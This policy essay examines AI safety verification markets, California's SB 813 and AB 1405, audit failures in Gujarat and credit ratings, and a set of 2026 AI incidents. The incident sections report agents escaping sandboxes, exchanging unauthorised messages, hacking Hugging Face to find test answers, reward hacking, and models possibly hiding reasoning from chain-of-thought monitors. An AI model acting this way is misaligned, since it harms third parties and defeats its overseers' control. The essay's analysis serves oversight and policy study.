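Developers would join for the legal protection. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of civil claims for injury and loss) over harm that a user caused by misusing its model. If a fraudster used the model to empty people's pension accounts, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer. The developer would still be liable if its model escaped during testing and defrauded people, or if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. Ball would accept weaker protection, such as one covering only incidents with less than $500 million of property damage.

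Ball defends the liability protection by comparing AI to the telephone and electricity. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks that making a developer pay for every misuse of a general-purpose technology would be like holding it liable for the harms of civilisation itself. He also objects that, without this protection, juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, in whatever order cases reached court.

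The protection leaves many victims with nobody to sue except a criminal who may have no money. It also weakens one of the conditions for learning from failure, that those who cause failures bear the consequences. The insurers who inspected steam boilers paid when a boiler exploded, but in Ball's scheme a verifier that certifies a dangerous model risks losing its licence and does not compensate anybody.

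A developer could lose its certificate for breaking the verifier's standards, and a verifier could lose its licence for negligence, such as ignoring its clients' violations. If a verifier lost its licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier.

Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $500 million. The developer should then prefer a strict verifier only if it thinks the lenient one has more than a 4 per cent chance of losing its licence in any year. It might reasonably expect a lower chance. The more developers a verifier has certified, the more disruption the commission would cause by closing it. American prosecutors faced a similar problem when they settled with KPMG over illegal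 tax shelters in 2005, because Arthur Andersen's collapse three years earlier had left only four large accounting firms.

### Discovering how to check a model

In *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball says his main reason for wanting several verifiers is that nobody yet knows how to measure the safety or reliability of AI systems, or what "human oversight" of them should mean in practice. He thinks governments should generally avoid pursuing goals they cannot define. Governments can also imprison people and seize their property, so they ought to change their rules slowly and predictably. A private verifier has no such powers and can safely revise its standards every few months.

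China's official standard for generative AI, as Hadfield and Clark describe it, requires developers to assemble at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second. The rule is clear, and officials produced it quickly, but a developer could train a model to do well on such questions without making it much safer against someone who disguises a request. Hadfield and Clark note that the standard's effects on quality and cost are still unknown.

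With several verifiers, one could pay experts to attack a model, another could use software to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, and a third could monitor samples of real use for signs of crime. Ball expects some verifiers to specialise, for example in open models or in start-ups that sell AI agents. He also expects advanced AI to make new methods possible, such as automatically written tests, which no agency could have put into a rule beforehand. Once a method had been shown to work, the government could make it compulsory. This applies Hayek's argument for competition as a discovery procedure to regulators instead of producers.

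Somebody still has to recognise which verifier's method is better. In Hadfield and Clark's market, the government can do this because it measures the outcome, whereas Ball wants private governance because nobody can yet define the outcome well. He suggests that lawmakers could later set targets, such as a maximum number of incidents that injure people or damage property. Such targets could work for fraud, which is common enough to count, but not for rare catastrophes. If one verifier's clients had a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, that verifier would still have a 74 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years (0.97¹⁰). A much better verifier, whose clients had a 1 per cent chance each year, would have a 90 per cent chance.

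Ball compared current AI policy to debating environmental permits on a spacecraft bound for Mars. A reader replied that permits would become urgent if someone planned to poison the colony's water. The reply is good because Ball's framework is meant for the most serious harms, and trial and error among verifiers would give the least information about those harms.

### What California enacted

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 was at first close to Ball's framework. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. Under the first draft, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. That draft also contained a legal presumption that could have protected certified developers in court, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate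 Bill SB813*. Later drafts gave the power to designate these bodies to a new state commission. One of those drafts, which the California State Assembly analysed, also provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that it creates a commission, but the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither a commission nor an advanced standard. It gives an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, until 1 January 2028 to do the following:

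- decide what applicants must submit, including the tests and methods they propose to use
- set criteria for designating verifiers, covering their expertise, their independence and how they handle conflicts of interest
- write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, for example for misleading statements, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

The agency must also convene working groups, with engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts among their members, to help identify standards.

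Hadfield and Clark's market starts with an outcome that verifiers must achieve, but the law sets none. The law also omits Ball's main incentive, because a developer that hires a verifier gains no immunity, and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of the system against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. That may help a careful developer persuade a jury. But an audit can produce a written list of faults that the developer failed to fix, so some developers may prefer not to be audited.

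The law also does little to spread what verifiers discover. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods, from which it can remove trade secrets. It does not have to report its findings, so rivals could read about a new method without learning whether it had detected any problems.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of a companion bill that Newsom signed on the same day. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that AI developers and users need to comply with California law. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work, must state what an audit failed to cover, and must keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can strike an auditor off the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client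 for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only during the audit, so an auditor can start discussing a job the day after signing the report.

Registration could become expensive for auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through fees. If the cost were $5 million and twenty auditors registered, each could owe $250,000 a year, which would deter the small newcomers that a competitive market needs.

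Neither law has produced a working institution yet. California has no designated verifiers because SB 813 does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The register of auditors may come two years after that. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards compulsory audits. Until California requires audits, most demand for verifiers will come from elsewhere, such as Illinois, which requires them, and a voluntary White House accord in which six companies accepted outside auditors.

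### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A developer that can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one, and a verifier may be lenient to win repeat business. Ball answers that developers need a good reputation to sell to banks and hospitals, so they would value a respected certificate. This incentive works only if those customers can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one.

Economists tested for this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit yearly reports from private auditors. The plants chose and paid the auditors, but the state pollution board licensed them and could disqualify those who lied. Licensing of this kind is also the main safeguard in the proposals for AI.

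Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with these differences:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not threaten to withhold payment or hire someone else next year.
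- Independent engineers visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Out of every 100 plants, auditors passed 93, of which at most 41 complied. A clean report was therefore almost worthless as evidence, because it raised the chance that a plant was complying from 41 per cent to at most about 44 per cent.

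Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the board reserved severe penalties for extreme violations.

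The trial introduced its main changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But it shows that licensing was not enough. Gujarat's auditors had long risked losing their licences, but the board seldom checked their readings, so they had little reason to fear this. In 2015 the board required random assignment across the state.

### Credit ratings

The same conflict of interest exists in finance, where companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Leniency was only part of the cause, because the agencies also relied on poor models of house prices.

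More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, a smaller rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch gained market share, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less accurately. The law required many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so a high rating was valuable to an issuer even if it was wrong. A certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits would also be valuable to the developer even if it was wrong.

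In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to the issuers of complex securities. The final law required only a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted it.

### Paying verifiers to be thorough

The government could pay verifiers itself, but a badly designed payment can also discourage careful work. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, compares two designs. Under the first, the government pays verifiers only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Under the second, it pays them unless it finds that they missed something they should have caught. The second works better in the model, because developers learn how thoroughly each verifier checks and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

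Suppose a thorough check costs a verifier $1 million more than a cursory one. Developers who expect a thorough check behave safely, and the rest take risks. If the government pays only for violations found, neither kind of verifier gets paid, because the thorough one has no violations to find and the cursory one misses them. The thorough verifier ends up $1 million worse off than the cursory one, so verifiers stop being thorough.

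Suppose the government pays each verifier $4 million but withholds the money when it finds a violation the verifier missed. If it finds half of these violations, a thorough verifier keeps $3 million and a cursory one expects $2 million. But if it finds only a fifth of them, the cursory verifier expects $3.2 million and does better. This design therefore also depends on the government checking often enough.

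### The trial's safeguards in California's law

SB 813 contains little of what the Gujarat trial introduced:

| Safeguard in the trial | SB 813 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Absent. A developer chooses its verifier, or does without one |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Absent. The developer may pay its verifier at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result |
| Repeated measurements on a random sample | Absent. The agency can act against poor work but does not have to repeat any tests |
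| Higher pay for accuracy | Absent |

The ban on fees that depend on the result is useful, but it does not remove a verifier's main temptation to be lenient, which is that it can still expect to lose the contract if the developer fails. AB 1405 does not help, since it does not treat reasonable pay from a client as a conflict of interest in itself. It also requires auditors to give their reports to the client rather than the state, so the agency would normally see a report only if it investigated a complaint.

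The agency could probably fix part of this itself by requiring applicants to accept random re-checks, since SB 813 lists only the minimum criteria for designation. A central pool and random assignment would almost certainly need another law that makes verification compulsory, because a developer could otherwise avoid any verifier it disliked by hiring none. Congress might prevent such a law through H.R. 9925, which, as introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new audit requirements on developers. The bill would probably not affect SB 813, which requires nothing of developers.

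An AI audit is harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke. Developers change their models often, and if two verifiers disagree about whether a model is dangerous, there may be no accepted way to tell which is right. A regulator can get around this by testing verifiers on models with planted faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could question the model but not inspect its weights or training data, failed. A regulator could give verifiers similar models from time to time, without saying which ones contained a fault, and publish how many faults each verifier found. This would let the regulator compare verifiers without waiting for a disaster, but it would measure only their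 ability to find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

Random assignment also conflicts with the competition that both Ball and Hadfield and Clark want, because verifiers would no longer have to attract customers. They could compete for the regulator's approval instead. If verifiers that found more of the planted faults received more assignments from the central pool, a verifier with a better method would still gain business, and developers would have no say in which verifiers got the work.

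## How AI developers responded to their own incidents in 2026

While California was still setting up its system of verifiers, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into other people's computers. Each company decided for itself how to respond. Because the two compete, build similar systems in somewhat different ways and can see some of each other's accidents, their responses are a fairly direct test of decentralised experimentation with advanced AI.

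### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which pursue a task by taking actions on a computer, and put each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

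OpenAI had several weeks of warning:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and the security team starts repairing it |
| By 8 July | Tests have resumed, and the agents are exchanging messages again |
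| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity on its own network and traces the attack to its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, but the break-in came about six weeks after the first sighting in late May. The people who handled the crash in July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen some of it. Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge can therefore arise inside one company. The FDA similarly failed to learn of a test shortage that was obvious to the laboratories.

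OpenAI already had tools that could have prevented much of this. It had software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works (its chain of thought) and flags signs of misbehaviour. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI was not running any such monitor on these tests. It had also left out the safeguards that its customers' models have, in order to measure the models' full capabilities. In later experiments, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up made agents over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

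The test made the attack worse. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have had no solution. They made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. The agents seldom gave up. Many already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read that a different version of the program was stricter.

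Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what the report notes. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorised exchanges. The investigators had six days on site, which gave them at most 18 working days in total, or one for about every 67 agents. This was enough time to establish what the agents were trying to do, but hardly enough to rule out other problems.

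### How Anthropic learned from OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Nine days later, on 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real computer systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic had overlooked some of the evidence for about three months but found it within days once it knew what to look for.

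The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sealed environment, whereas the Claude models were in an environment run by another organisation, where somebody had mistakenly left the internet connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic did not attribute their behaviour entirely to this confusion, and also described them as reckless because they took harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

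On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Government testers can therefore have the same kind of accident as private ones, and moving all such tests into a government laboratory would not have removed the danger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the attack on Hugging Face, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

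Anthropic also used OpenAI's accident in an experiment. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a flawed task rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

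The comparison between the model before and after training is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause this sort of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's public models are safe, because another model simulated the computers under attack and Anthropic assessed its own models. Anthropic thinks flawed training tasks contributed to its own incidents but does not claim they were the only cause.

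Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices. Testers should check that the sandbox is sealed before each test, tell the model explicitly what it may not do, and monitor it as it works. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, which addresses the problem OpenAI had just found with its 198 unsolved tasks.

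This is close to what Polanyi meant by mutual adjustment. One developer published a failure, a rival found its own failures within days, and others could then learn from the rival's experiment. But the adjustment depended on publication, and Hugging Face had published first. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have been as open if the company its agents broke into had not noticed.

### Who paid

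The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one of its servers. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the attack, but had to contain it, investigate it and report it to the police. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's own customers, who benefit from its research, lost no data and had no interruption in service.

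By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This shows that outsiders were exposed to OpenAI's mistakes far more often than anyone knew in July. The total is that high partly because OpenAI decided to search its old records, and it does not mean there were 100 attacks on the scale of July's.

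For OpenAI, the main consequences of its mistakes were research delays and the cost of tightening security. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the case would probably raise questions about liability. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the state wins, OpenAI may bear more of the cost of the incidents, but a court could take years to decide, and a penalty paid to California would not necessarily compensate the companies whose systems the agents entered.

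### The pauses

Right after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code. It also locked away the model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, partly because an upcoming model, Astra, might have crossed a critical threshold for hacking ability.

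OpenAI's new rules require it to use its existing chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above a certain level of capability use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever the model is doing.

In another incident in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways out, some previously unknown, even though the company had been strengthening those systems since July. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It also shelved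 the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several other weaknesses during an earlier review, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

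Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after its incidents, and stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also slowed down earlier in the year without a public accident prompting it. In February it threw away three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

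These efforts show that a developer can sometimes correct a fault before it hurts anyone. But Anthropic acknowledged that the efforts had overlooked tests, especially those run by other organisations, where its incidents happened. It had focused most on the parts of its work that it already considered risky.

Much of the progress depends on chain-of-thought monitors, which are useful only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is going to do. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. If models learned to do that, incidents might continue without developers seeing them. One of the investigators of the July attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Developers could try again after the failures of 2026,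 but as Yudkowsky and Soares would point out, this doesn't guarantee that they could do so after a failure involving a more capable system.

Each pause ended when the developer was satisfied with its own repairs. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, the regulator makes that judgment, because a developer bears only part of the harm and so tends to resume too early.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

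On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he called for slower development of advanced models. He also pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for OpenAI that day and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord did not settle who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or who they would report to. President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

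Anthropic carried out its pledge first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements a month later with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's arrangement with METR differs a good deal from OpenAI's with Apollo, even though each involves six evaluators:

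| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Tools and information broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list |
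| Publication | METR needs no prior approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What employees say | No special restriction reported | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic gave the AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. UA.News adds that METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

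Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concluded that OpenAI had plausibly met its commitment under the accord but not Altman's promise. The short terms of the pilots support his conclusion. Apollo's lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of only six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

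Apollo secured one useful protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the organisation may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that information is missing, though not what it is.

An evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak, and a list of approved employees is unlikely to reassure them.

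These arrangements share the main weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits, because the developer chooses the evaluator and decides how much the evaluator can see. Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire apparently declined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which may help, but assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common pool would help more.

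Competition did help in one respect. Altman matched Amodei's pledge within hours, and critics could later compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's instead of with an ideal. The comparison has not forced OpenAI to offer the same access. A developer can get much of the credit for such a pledge just by making it, while outsiders need months to find out what it means in practice.

### Adaptation buffers and restricted release

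Developers can have accidents with models that are good at hacking, and criminals may also use such models deliberately once they can get them. In her essay against nonproliferation, Toner proposed making use of the adaptation buffer, the period before a new capability becomes widely available.

The first developer to reach a new capability usually needs a lot of computing power. Others then reach it with less as methods improve and spread, until somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it. Toner argued that governments should expect this process rather than count on stopping it, and should use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences. For hacking, this means finding and repairing flaws in important software before most attackers have tools that can find them.

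Restricted release is an attempt to use the buffer in this way. Anthropic lets selected partners use Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, while the public gets models such as Claude Fable 5, which block prohibited hacking. Defenders can then look for weaknesses with a better tool than most criminals have.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put two leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. If that lag continues, a hacking ability that first appeared in April would become available between August and November to anyone who could run a large open model. OpenAI also expected open models to soon match the abilities of its July agents.

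Frontier developers can do a lot in a few months. Anthropic's security campaign began in early April, and most teams had met its targets by early summer. But Anthropic could reassign 150 engineers and stop other work, whereas a hospital with two computer technicians must wait for its suppliers to fix their software and then find time to install the updates.

A flaw that OpenAI found while testing its defences shows how long a fix can take to reach users. The flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone recognised it as a security problem, but they did not release a new version. The public version therefore kept the flaw for at least seven more months, which matches the upper end of the institute's estimate. The developers would surely have moved faster if they had known the danger. Powerful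 models helped to reveal it, which is a good argument for giving such models to defenders early.

Developers can also lengthen the buffer by giving defenders early access. If the lag is measured from a closed model's public release, giving defenders the model two months earlier would give them 6 to 9 months in total. But each developer currently chooses which defenders get access, so a small software project that much of the internet relies on may be left out because nobody thought of it.

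The buffer did not protect Hugging Face, because the model that led the attack was never available outside OpenAI. Toner's proposal deals with misuse after a capability spreads, so it must be combined with controls on what developers do inside their laboratories. Restricting release can draw attention away from the risks of that internal work if people assume that an unreleased model cannot hurt them.

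### Learning quickly or slowing down together

The developers' record in 2026 supports two different readings. The first is that they learned quickly without a regulator. OpenAI published a detailed account within seven weeks of the attack. Anthropic checked its own tests within days, and both companies paused valuable work and changed their procedures. A legislature would have needed much longer, and in May 2026 few legislators could have written a useful rule about agents leaving messages for one another.

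On the second reading, competition prevents any one developer from slowing down enough. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, called for greater coordination on the pace of development. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed it. In August, Anthropic said it wanted AI companies to promptly adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for setting a common pace. Amodei's essay followed two weeks later.

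Suppose, as a made-up example, that a two-month pause by one developer would prevent expected harm worth 10 to itself and 60 to outsiders. The pause costs the developer 30 if its rivals carry on, mostly in lost customers, but only 5 if everyone pauses. The developer will not pause alone, because 30 is more than 10, but it would join a pause that was binding on everyone, because 5 is less than 10. It would also pause alone if it had to pay for all the harm, because 70 is more than 30. Liability can therefore partly replace coordination, but only for harms that a company could afford to pay for.

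Both companies paused alone, so competition does not make pausing alone impossible. But most of the pauses lasted days or weeks. Anthropic admitted that by the spring it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, as one would expect from a company in a race. There is also little sign that the pauses slowed the field as a whole. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR on 20 November that models were still getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

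The two readings probably apply to different kinds of repair. A developer gains directly from a stronger sandbox or a better monitor, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. Companies have good reason to make these repairs quickly and can often copy them from each other. Holding back a model until researchers understand why it misbehaves mainly protects outsiders and gives rivals time to catch up, so developers are much less likely to do enough of it on their own.

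A central authority could have helped address one part of the July attack even if it knew no more about AI than OpenAI did. If developers had been required to report near misses as well as actual harm, the team that saw the agents' messages in late May would have had to tell someone outside the company, and probably OpenAI's own security team too. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but messages between agents in a training run probably would not have qualified.

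Coordinated pacing would require much more authority. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, which may be why Anthropic wanted the mechanism to be lawful and thought the government would need to be involved. Someone would also have to check that companies were complying. The companies calling for coordination are among the leaders, and a slower race could protect their position. That is a reason to be careful about who designs the rules, but their account of the race may still be right.

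A pause among the American leaders would also shorten the next adaptation buffer. If they stopped for three months while developers of open models continued at the same pace, the lag of 4 to 7 months would shrink to 1 to 4 months, and defenders would have less time to prepare for the next capability. The lag would shrink less if the developers of open models depend on copying the leaders, because they would have less to copy. If they don't, the pause would also have to include them to preserve the buffer.
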